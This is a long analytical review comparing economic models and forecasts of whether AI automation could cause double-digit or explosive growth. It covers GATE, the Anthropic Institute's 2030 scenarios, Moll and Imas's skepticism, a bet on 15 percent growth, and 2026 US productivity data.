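Even a rise in Φ from 0.95 to 0.98 increases long-run growth from 19 to 41 percent. An automation rate of 1.75 percent instead of 1.7 would bring Φ to 1. The more exact formula, which includes capital's share of income, is just as sensitive. In that formula, Φ passes 1 if capital's share settles above about 38 percent, and in 2023 it was 42 percent.

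Some of these inputs have little evidence behind them. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5 percent for people's improvement "via introspection", to fit the low baseline they found in past data. People's improvement and automation together should have raised labour productivity by 2.9 percent a year, but it rose by only 2.3 percent. Jones and Tonetti attribute the missing 0.6 points, the "unexplained drag", to other causes, such as a worse allocation of resources, and assume that these slowly disappear. Their disappearance would eventually add at least 0.6 points to growth, so part of the acceleration in the past-automation scenario does not come from the feedback loop.

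At σ = 0.5, the drag would have to be 1.4 points a year to fit the same data, so part of the jump in Φ to 1.30 comes from assuming that a larger drag goes away.

### Will automation speed up?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) responds to an earlier version of the paper. Coey finds the historical estimates reasonable but objects that the model contains little specific to AI and would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago.

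One of Coey's objections is that new ideas in the model improve machines equally at all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding them back. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, supports this with a model in which machines get better at a task as they collect data on it. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, capital flows to the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps advancing. But companies also had reasons to automate their bottlenecks before AI, and the historical automation rate already includes the results. Coey's objection therefore changes the forecast only if AI makes it easier to direct research at bottlenecks.

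Coey also points out that the model has only one stock of ideas, so AI research cannot improve itself separately from everything else. This matters because the returns to research seem to be much higher for AI software than for the whole economy. It matters most in the computer scenario, which represents AI only as faster improvement in all machines.

Two more of Coey's suggestions would change the inputs to Φ. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower β, and choose better experiments, which would raise λ. It could also make people better at the tasks they keep. Jones and Tonetti exclude this by assuming that either a person or a machine does each task. In practice, a nurse with a good diagnostic tool may do the same job better. In the table above, an extra half a percentage point of human improvement a year would be enough for an explosion.

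McCluskey's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) focuses on the speed of automation. McCluskey expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario of the version discussed there, mainly because McCluskey thinks robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030. The slow scenario implies the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and caring for a confused patient with dementia at night. McCluskey expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at any such task that economic growth depends on.

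The data cannot settle this disagreement, because they end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have had much effect. They also mostly describe single-purpose machines, so they are weak evidence about robots that can learn many jobs. McCluskey's main evidence for a break in the trend is the rapid growth of METR's time horizon. That measure is based on software and research tasks, and applying it to wiring a building is McCluskey's own extrapolation. Jones uses self-driving cars as a warning in the slides, because more than 20 years have passed since the 2005 driverless-vehicle race organised by DARPA, a US defence research agency.

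McCluskey also argues that σ no longer matters once human labour is not the weak link. This is true in Jones and Tonetti's model, where growth explodes at any σ if machines do everything. In a real economy, energy, land and materials could become the next weak links, and with a low σ they would hold back output as human tasks do now. McCluskey expects energy to be such a limit. The model includes neither energy nor land, so it is too optimistic about growth after full automation.

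Jones and Tonetti's central case meets the network model's condition that automation must advance fast enough to offset bottlenecks. Firms automate new tasks just quickly enough to keep capital's share of income steady, even as machines become far more plentiful. Bottlenecks therefore need not prevent an explosion in either model. The models differ mainly in the strength of the feedback. The network model has a separate and very high return for chip research, while Jones and Tonetti use a single return for all ideas.

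Capital's share holds steady because of the curve Jones and Tonetti chose to describe how much harder each remaining task is to automate. They fitted the curve to data from 1950 to 2023, when people still did at least 19 percent of tasks, so its shape for the hardest tasks is an assumption. If those tasks are harder to automate than the curve implies, capital's share will fall and growth will slow. If they are easier, automation will finish sooner and growth could explode even with Φ at 0.95.

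Jones expects a large change that takes decades. In the published essay, translated into Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), he writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates almost all weak links. Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, but he finished the essay before the company contacted him.

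## Double-digit growth within 15 years: two simulations and a bet against it

Growth can reach 10 percent a year long before it explodes, or without ever exploding. In GATE, a simulation from the research group Epoch AI, growth passes 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. In a simulation from the Anthropic Institute, growth in 2030 ranges from 2.4 to 15.4 percent, depending on how quickly AI improves and spreads. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and Moll has bet $40,000 on a related claim.

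### GATE: 20 percent growth with 30 percent of tasks automated

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an integrated assessment model, meaning it combines a model of a technology with a model of the economy. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks. AI and people together produce output, part of which pays for further investment. The model calculates how much investment would be worthwhile, including the extra cost of expanding quickly.

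Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the default settings, world growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth of 30 percent a year, which they call "explosive", requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of these tasks. Their term means something different from a growth explosion, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

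These results do not depend on tasks being easy to substitute for one another. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.61, so the tasks left to people hold back output. But even with such bottlenecks, partial automation can cause a large one-off rise in output. If all tasks are equally important and AI can do unlimited amounts of the ones it has mastered, total labour input can rise by at most these factors:

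| Tasks AI can do | People move to the remaining tasks | People cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 50% | 5.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 21-fold | 6.4-fold |

A 2.5-fold rise over five years is growth of about 20 percent a year, and output can grow that fast if buildings and machines keep up. Spread over 30 years, the same rise would add only 3 percent a year. GATE's growth rates are therefore high largely because automation happens quickly in the model.

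Research has a limited role in GATE, which includes improvements in chips and AI algorithms but no growth in TFP. Better medicines or materials therefore do not add to output, and the difficulty of finding ideas outside computing does not affect the results. GATE also leaves out the software intelligence explosion. Potlogea and Ho explain that software could become many times more efficient within a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000 percent. Fast growth in GATE comes mostly from the economic loop, in which output pays for more AI workers.

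Potlogea and Ho do not take the default forecast literally. It has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They added three optional features to make the model less aggressive:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors don't know how much AI will be able to automate. They see a 50 percent chance that it will never get past 30 percent of tasks.
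- People whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other tasks.

With all three switched on, growth is still 12 percent a year, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the 20th century, when 40 percent of tasks are automated. It passes 30 percent around the time of full automation.

A bigger problem is that these figures rely on GATE's calculation that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of its output. That is 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and AI could eventually do much of their work, so reaching full automation sooner would be worth an enormous sum. Assuming that developers capture only part of the gains and that investors are uncertain lowers the figure only to about 15 percent of output.

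Potlogea and Ho take this partly as evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they acknowledge that investors may see problems the model leaves out. The second explanation deserves considerable weight, because GATE's growth depends on investment that did not happen. In the model, firms also start using AI as soon as it can do a task, and automating manual work does not require developing robots. GATE shows that bottlenecks alone do not rule out double-digit growth, but it is poor evidence about when such growth might begin.

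### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, treat the spread of AI as an assumption that readers can change, and they attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents an interactive version. Anton Korinek also co-developed the network model, and Charles Jones co-developed the model of weak links. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) describes Korinek as head of transformative AI economic studies at Anthropic, which sells AI, but *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* states that its views are the authors' own.

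The model covers the United States up to 2030. AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of workers. To a first approximation, its effect on productivity is:

rise in TFP = labour's share of income × tasks AI could do × how often people use it for them × gain per use

In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of all tasks by 2030, people use it for 60 percent of that work, and it makes the work about 2.2 times as productive (a gain of 0.8 in logarithms). Multiplying 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 gives about 14 percent, and the exact solution is 13.4 percent. GDP rises by more, to 32 percent above its path without AI, largely because the capital stock is 56 percent larger.

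| | Mid-2026 | 2030, modest | 2030, substantial | 2030, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of these done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
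| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Stock of ideas compared with no AI | – | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

(The mid-2026 figures for labour's share and unemployment are the model's values without AI.)

The extreme scenario requires the share of work done with AI to rise 21-fold in three and a half years, doubling about every ten months. Korinek told NPR that AI would have no economic impact if it "can do amazing things but nobody uses it."

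The extreme scenario also requires a great deal of new capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what owners can charge for its use. They acknowledge that five years of saving at past rates would not supply this much, but argue that investors worldwide finance AI computing and that computing capacity takes only a year or two to build. If the capital stock grows by 1 percent instead of 3, GDP rises by 21 percent instead of 32. If investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, GDP rises by 43 percent.

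Nothing in the model would keep growth at 15 percent after 2030. AI already does 30 percent of all tasks by then, and the model caps that share at 62 percent, the proportion of tasks that are cognitive. AI's share could therefore double only once more. Continued growth at that pace would have to come from other sources, such as robots or much faster research.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expect from AI and entered the answers into the model. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question the model needs, the median answers imply growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. A quarter gave answers that imply growth of about 10 percent or more. Most respondents, however, have no special knowledge of how fast AI will advance.

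### Why research adds so little by 2030

The model includes an ideas production function with λ = 1 and takes its idea difficulty from Bloom and colleagues. Their β of 3.1 becomes 2.86 after two changes of units. First, ideas in this model make workers more productive, and labour earns 60 percent of income, so a 1 percent larger stock of ideas raises TFP by 0.6 percent. This lowers β to 0.6 × 3.1, or 1.86. Second, the model measures research input in goods instead of researchers. Researchers' wages rise with the stock of ideas, so the same amount of goods pays for fewer of them, which adds 1 to β. The returns to research are then 1 ÷ 2.86, or 0.35.

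Society spends about 3.5 percent of GDP on research in 2024, and this share rises slowly with or without AI. In the extreme scenario, GDP and research input are both 32 percent higher in 2030 than without AI. If research input stayed that much higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10 percent larger, but this would take decades. By 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent larger. It grows by 2.02 percent a year instead of 1.67, which accounts for about a third of a point of the 13.4 percentage points added to GDP growth.

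A lower β would barely change this result. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, 32 percent more research would raise the growth of ideas to only about 2.2 percent a year. The effect is small because research input rises only as much as GDP. AI could increase research input much more if it automated research faster than the rest of the economy, as it seems to be doing in AI companies.

In this model, research also has no effect on AI itself. Korinek and colleagues set the gain per use in advance for each scenario, and that number already includes any self-improvement of AI. They also leave out further improvements in machines that were already doing their tasks before 2024, although such improvements drive growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. Korinek and colleagues say that their model therefore cannot produce a growth explosion and probably gives a lower bound on AI's effect on innovation.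 The scenarios estimate how much growth could come from using AI in ordinary work, but they are little help in judging whether automated research would make growth accelerate.

### Moll and Imas: why powerful AI may not mean double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. But they consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than growth above 10 percent. They stress that this is not a precise forecast, and they leave open what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100.

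They are responding to people in the AI industry who expect far more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s.

Moll and Imas suggest asking how much richer we will be in 15 years before asking how fast the economy will grow. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make us ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth starts slowly, it has to be faster later to reach the same level. For example, if it stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling output by the end of the fifteenth takes 6.1 percent a year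 over the remaining ten.

This exercise makes double-digit growth sound less plausible, but it is not evidence against such growth, because a person in 1800 would have found today's incomes equally hard to imagine. It is most useful for checking whether someone who predicts 15 percent growth also expects the economy that growth would produce.

Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. In a textbook model where machines do all the work, the growth rate is:

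growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − yearly wear

In Korinek and colleagues' model, the economy produces about 29 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital, and capital loses 5 percent of its value annually. If machines did all the work at that ratio and people invested a quarter of output, the economy would grow by about 2 percent a year. If each dollar of machines produced 60 cents a year instead, it would grow by 10 percent. Full automation therefore leads to fast growth only if machines are also cheap and productive enough, or if people invest much more.

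According to Moll and Imas, five assumptions all have to hold for double-digit growth:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting their spending to things that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
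- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research and development.

The speed of automation appears decisive in both simulations. GATE assumes AI replaces workers as soon as it can, and Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario requires a 21-fold rise in AI use. Slower automation could eventually produce the same economy, but growth in any one year would be lower.

The assumption about spending is a version of the theory of weak links. If AI makes legal advice almost free, people may buy more of it, but they will probably spend much of the savings on things like housing, personal care and live performances. Both simulations include this effect (σ is 0.61 in GATE and 0.5 in the Anthropic Institute's model), and both can still reach double-digit growth for a time.

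A lack of buyers could limit growth more than either simulation shows. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income in 2030 is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. If the owners of capital save most of their gains and firms see too few customers to justify new investment, output will fall short of what the economy could produce. Korinek and colleagues leave out this feedback. Governments could counter it by transferring income or lowering interest rates, so weak demand seems more likely to interrupt fast growth than to prevent it for 15 years.

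Cyber incidents would also have to be severe or frequent to change long-run growth much. An attack that permanently destroyed 5 percent of output would cancel half a year of growth at 10 percent but lower average growth over 15 years by only about a third of a percentage point. The larger risk is that repeated attacks would make firms reluctant to let AI run important systems, which would slow automation.

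### How much automated research would have to contribute

The assumption about automated research is most closely tied to idea difficulty. Under Korinek and colleagues' values, ideas raise output per worker by 1.67 percent a year without AI. We calculate from these values that for ideas alone to bring GDP growth to 10 percent, research input would have to rise almost sixfold at once. It would then have to keep growing by about 28 percent a year, because each 1 percent of progress makes further progress 2.86 percent harder.

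By Benjamin Jones's formula for research tasks, research could go six times as fast if machines took over half of researchers' tasks and became about 40 times as productive as they are now. But with half the tasks left to people, research on a given budget could never go more than nine times as fast. Even if research budgets grew along with GDP, research would reach that limit within about three years, and growth would then fall. To keep growth at 10 percent through research alone, AI would have to take over nearly all research tasks, including laboratory work and clinical trials. Moll and Imas therefore have good reason to doubt that such growth will happen soon.

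However, the five assumptions probably don't all have to hold. GATE produces growth above 20 percent with no TFP growth. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent even though ideas contribute almost nothing extra. If AI can do a large share of ordinary work and firms adopt it quickly, the economy can grow at double-digit rates for several years without explosive progress in research. Automated research matters more for whether such growth could last after AI has taken over the tasks it can do.

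Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* supports this distinction. Much of a researcher's job requires skills besides reasoning, such as carrying out long projects independently, keeping track of a lot of context, and working with images and other kinds of information. An AI that could do the whole job could therefore do most other jobs too, which would create far more economic value than research alone. If this is right, fully automated research and broad automation would become possible at about the same time. But AI might automate most of software research before it can run a laboratory or a building site.

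Moll and Imas also point out that GDP may miss some of what people gain from AI. For example, free medical advice that replaces a paid appointment makes people better off but can lower measured GDP. Measured growth could therefore stay in single digits even if living standards improved faster.

### The bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet Moll and Andrew Ho that US real GDP per person would rise by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). MacAskill and his partners put up $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Ho. Moll contributed $40,000 of the $240,000.

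The rules exclude a rebound from a recession. GDP per person in some quarter has to be at least 15 percent above its level in every quarter a year or more earlier. Suppose it falls from 100 to 90 in a recession and is back at 104 a year later. It has grown almost 16 percent over the year but is only 4 percent above its old peak, so the rebound would not count. The rules also count only human beings as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

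At odds of 4 to 1, the bet breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20 percent. If both sides care only about the expected payout, MacAskill's side thinks the probability is higher than that and Moll's side thinks it is lower. MacAskill's side may need a probability well above 20 percent to find the bet attractive, because money would probably be worth less to them in an economy growing that fast. MacAskill avoids part of this problem, since Moll would pay any winnings of his to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

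The bet tests a narrower claim than the one in Moll and Imas's essay. It requires 15 percent growth instead of 10, and it ends in early 2034, whereas their claim runs until sometime between 2036 and 2041. If growth reached 12 percent in 2032, Moll would win the bet but the essay would be wrong. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would narrowly win, since GDP per person would grow by about 16 percent in the year to January 2030. In the substantial scenario, Moll would win easily.

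Economists have mostly treated the bet as a real disagreement. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a blog post, calls it "genuine and important" and sides with Moll. People have made similar bets over longer periods. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett has bet Ted Sanders that by 2043, world output or energy use will exceed its earlier peak by more than 30 percent in a single year. Bryan Caplan, the economist who writes Bet On It, has offered to bet against Barnett on the same theme.

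Potlogea and Ho make the main opposing argument in an earlier essay. A standard model with plausible values often produces a surge in growth, so they find it hard to understand how economists can be highly confident that one will not happen. But their example of extreme confidence is giving less than a 1 percent chance to growth above 30 percent by the end of the century. Moll and Imas make no such claim, so one could accept both positions.

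### US growth in 2026

The latest US growth figures are strong but far below double digits. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much GDP would grow over a year if it kept up the quarter's pace, so GDP actually rose about 1.1 percent during the quarter.

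The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, gives the corresponding figures for labour productivity, or output per hour, in businesses outside farming:

| Labour productivity growth | Annual rate |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
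| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

The quarterly figure is the highest since 2020, but growth over the past year is only slightly above the average since 1947. Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the years before, though this period began well before firms could use today's AI. Manufacturing productivity fell in the third quarter and has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019.

Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that annual rates of GDP growth ranged from 0.1 percent in early 2025 to 4.3 percent in the latest quarter. The figures also change after publication. The first estimate of productivity growth, reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was 1.3 points below the revised one. Chinn (2026) notes in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* that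 GDP growth for the quarter was revised up by 0.9 points, and that forecasters currently estimate slower growth of about 2.9 percent in the next quarter.

GATE's default forecast of 23 percent world growth in 2027 already looks wrong. The head of the International Monetary Fund says spending on AI is keeping world growth near 3 percent (Stan, 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*). Growth would have to rise more than sevenfold within a year to match the forecast. The role of AI spending is also a reason for caution about growth in countries that are building or equipping data centres, because some of it comes from producing AI hardware and would occur even if AI had not yet made anyone more productive.

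Even Moll and Imas's baseline is high by recent standards. If hours worked keep growing by 0.4 percent a year, as they have since 2019, GDP growth of 4.7 percent would require productivity to grow by about 4.3 percent a year for 15 years, almost twice as fast as it has since 2019. GDP growth of 10 percent would require productivity to grow about four times as fast as it has.

Labour's share of business output fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. The direction matches all three of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. But labour's share had been falling for decades before generative AI, so the new low does not tell us which scenario, if any, is under way. (The scenarios start from 60 percent because they use a broader measure of income.)

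We cannot yet distinguish the three scenarios using GDP or productivity either. With the mid-2026 values, the TFP formula implies that AI has so far raised TFP by only 0.25 to 0.4 percent in total. The latest revision raised estimated productivity growth over the past year by about as much, from 2.1 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent.

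According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI improves, spreads and raises productivity, although other economic shocks could hide the early signs. Data on AI use at work may help sooner than GDP. By assumption, AI does about 2 percent of all tasks in January 2028 in the model's modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one.

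## Where the calculations part, and the probabilities drawn from them

In three of the models covered so far, r is about a third, either for all research or for research outside computing. Yet output can become infinite within six years in the network model, takes about 40 years to become infinite in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, and cannot become infinite in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. Changing one assumption at a time shows what causes the difference.

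### The 13 percent threshold under other assumptions

In the network model with σ = 1, the threshold is 1 divided by the sum of four weights: 1 for goods production, r for software research, r for chip research, and r ÷ 0.6 for general research. We calculated the thresholds below with this formula; Davidson and colleagues did not publish them. Every row except the last assumes that AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector.

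| Changed assumption | Sum of weights | Share of human tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.53 | 13% |
| r for general research doubles to 0.64 | 8.07 | 12% |
| r for general research falls to zero | 7.00 | 14% |
| r for software doubles to 2 | 8.53 | 12% |
| r for software halves to 0.5 | 7.03 | 14% |
| r for chips falls from 5 to 1 | 3.53 | 28% |
| r for chips falls to 0.32 | 2.85 | 35% |
| r is 0.32 for all research | 2.17 | 46% |
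| AI does no software or chip research | 1.53 | 65% |

The difficulty of finding ideas in the economy as a whole hardly matters here, but only because chip research has such a large weight. With Ekerdt and Wu's corrected r of 1.08, the highest of the estimates adjusted for researchers' ability, the threshold would still be 11 percent. If AI did no software or chip research, though, doubling r for general research would lower the threshold from 65 to 48 percent.

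The return to chip research matters far more, and the estimate of 5 comes from decades when engineers could keep shrinking transistors. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) also starts from 5. That figure falls to 3 if human thinking makes up only 60 percent of the input to chip research. It then doubles to 6 because better chips allow more capable AI models as well as more copies of them. Forethought lowers it to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and slightly further because experts expect current chip technology to reach physical limits. With an r of 4, the threshold is 15 percent.

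A threshold of 13 percent is close to the share of tasks AI does in 2030 in the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, and a threshold of 28 percent is close to the share in its extreme scenario. But the Institute's figures include tasks people do with AI's help, so they overstate how much work AI has taken over.

### If human tasks are essential

The thresholds in the table don't apply when σ is below 1, because the outcome then depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks.

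Many forecasters call growth of 30 percent a year "explosive". Suppose machines have become so plentiful that only human tasks limit output, and people do not get any better at those tasks. Output per person can then keep growing by 30 percent a year only if people's share of tasks halves about every five years at σ = 0.5, or every four years at σ = 0.3. People's share has halved about every 41 years since 1950, by Jones and Tonetti's estimates.

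Automation would therefore have to be eight to eleven times as fast as in the past. Economists' disagreement about σ accounts for only a small part of that gap. For growth to explode, automation would have to speed up further.

This explains much of the difference between the models. Partial automation is enough for a growth explosion in the network model's headline results, where σ is 1, but in Jones and Tonetti's model growth is held back until automation reaches the last tasks. The Anthropic Institute's scenarios end in 2030, with people still doing most of the work.

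### If machines do everything

Once machines do all the work, they can produce more machines even if the human population doesn't grow. Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would by itself raise growth sharply. Automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone.

Idea difficulty then mostly affects timing. Suppose machines do all the work in goods production and research, and a constant share of output goes to research. The stock of machines grows by 10 percent a year at first and technology by 1 percent, λ is 1, and machines do not wear out. We calculate that output becomes infinite after these times:

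| β | r | Years until output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 40 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 64 |

Making ideas six times as hard to find, as measured by β, delays the explosion by 38 years but does not prevent it. Output grows by 11 percent a year from the start in all three cases.

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu explains why such a low r can be enough. A company that doubles its machines and AI workers can run a second copy of everything it already does, which roughly doubles output. New ideas then only have to add a little more for growth to accelerate.

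*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) also considers the case where a second set of machines and AI workers adds less output than the first, for example because land is scarce. With an r of 0.32, growth still explodes if doubling all machines and AI workers raises output by more than about 60 percent. To prevent an explosion, inputs in fixed supply would have to account for about a third of production, or a sixth if r were half as high. Idea difficulty can therefore still decide the outcome if shortages of land, energy or materials severely limit production.

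Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the same work, says this is unlikely to happen soon. It estimates that energy use could grow about a thousandfold and the area of cities about a hundredfold. These estimates cover how much room there is for growth, but not how quickly people could build the power plants and cities.

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate what it would take for growth to exceed 30 percent a year without new ideas. They estimate that enough computing hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If an AI running on that hardware could do the work of an average US worker, people would have to invest about 20 percent of output for growth to pass 30 percent. By their formula, an AI worker that cost twice as much would require investing 32 percent of output, and one that cost ten times as much would require investing all output. The result depends heavily on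 the price of an AI worker, which would be higher for the many jobs that also require a robot.

### Simulations that rarely explode

In January 2024, Almeida and colleagues concluded that a growth explosion was not imminent. They looked only at AI's effect on research. They left out full automation of goods production, the case in which growth explodes most easily, because it would require artificial general intelligence, which they placed in "the realms of science fiction".

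They ran their model of two fields that help each other, AI and general technology, with five sets of values, all with λ = 0.8:

| β, general technology | β, AI | Yearly growth in researchers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.4 | +1% | Steady growth of 1.6% (general) and 5.2% (AI) |
| 3.1 | 0.4 | −1% | Growth rates of −1.6% and −5.2% |
| 3.1 | −0.4 | −1% | Explosion, except from one exact path |
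| −1 | −2 | +1% | Explosion |
| −1 | −2 | −1% | Explosion |

(The negative growth rates cannot be right, because research in this model never destroys ideas. With fewer and fewer researchers, growth would fade towards zero.)

Growth explodes only in the cases where β is negative for at least one field, so that each discovery there makes the next percentage gain easier. Growth in such a field would explode even with a constant number of human researchers and no help from AI. Almeida and colleagues cite one study that supports a slightly negative β, in which Klüppel and Knott found no sign of fishing out. But research effort has risen for decades without accelerating growth, so a negative β for the whole economy is hard to believe.

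Growth can also explode in this model without a negative β. Even in the first row, growth would explode if β for AI were 0.2, as Bloom and colleagues' chip data imply, instead of 0.4. The combinations that lead to an explosion are therefore less unusual than the five examples suggest.

Almeida and colleagues also modeled two other ways AI could help. In one model, AI lets researchers discard dead ends sooner, which raises λ. Growth then explodes if the number of researchers grows and collapses if it shrinks, so AI affects only how soon this happens. In the other, AI helps people use past discoveries, and long-run growth still follows the population.

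In several of their simulations, AI technology grows very quickly and then slows down. With the values from Bloom and colleagues, the rapid growth lasts about ten years. A decade of rapid AI progress would therefore be compatible with their conclusion.

### Published probabilities

Tom Davidson, who later co-developed the network model, made the best-known early forecast in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He also quotes one by Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague. The table compares both with later forecasts.

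| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, quoted in 2021 | AI that makes the world economy grow by 20–30% a year, by 2050 | about 50% |
| Cotra, quoted in 2021 | The same, by 2100 | about 80% |
| Davidson, 2021 | World growth above 30% a year by 2100, if sufficiently advanced AI exists | 30% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | Widespread automation, then world growth above 30% a year, by 2100 | about 50% |
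| Forethought, 2025 | AI progress accelerates through better software alone | about 50% |
| Forethought, 2025 | … through better chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Forethought, 2025 | … through building more chips alone | about 80% |
| Forethought, 2025 | … through software and chip technology together | about 75% |
| Forethought, 2025 | … through all three together | about 90% |

None of these probabilities is for a growth explosion as we define it. Growth could reach 30 percent for a few years and then fall, or AI progress could accelerate without much effect on GDP.

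Davidson bases his view largely on history. World growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. In his account, more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies has been steady since about 1900. AI could restore the loop by taking the place of the additional people.

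Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a simple curve to the historical data, and it reaches infinite output by 2047. Davidson does not treat this as a forecast. He gives more weight to recent steady growth when looking a few years ahead, partly because the recent data are better. The 30 percent figure that Erdil and Besiroglu report depends mainly on whether AI can replace people in both production and research.

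Cotra gives very fast growth a much higher probability than Davidson does. Her definition of the technology includes its effect on growth, so her 80 percent chance of such AI is also an 80 percent chance of very fast growth. Davidson gives only a 30 percent chance of explosive growth even if the AI exists, although his threshold for growth is somewhat higher.

Erdil and Besiroglu are also more optimistic than Davidson, and the gap is wider than the table shows because their 50 percent allows for the possibility that AI never automates most work. They rely mainly on growth models in which machines can replace people in nearly all tasks. The objections they take most seriously are strict regulation, automation that takes a century or more, and AI that people cannot trust to work unsupervised.

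They think growth might stay below 30 percent a year if AI can safely do only three quarters of all tasks and the rest are hard to replace. With σ = 0.5, AI could then raise total labour input at most 16-fold. If that increase took ten years and output kept pace, growth would average 32 percent a year. If it took thirty years, growth would average about 10 percent. So this limited automation could not cause a growth explosion, but it could still produce what Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive growth.

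Clancy and Besiroglu debated the issue in *The Great Inflection?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. They began with the disagreement between many people working on AI, who expect dramatic change once AI can do most cognitive work, and many economists, who doubt that growth will speed up so much.

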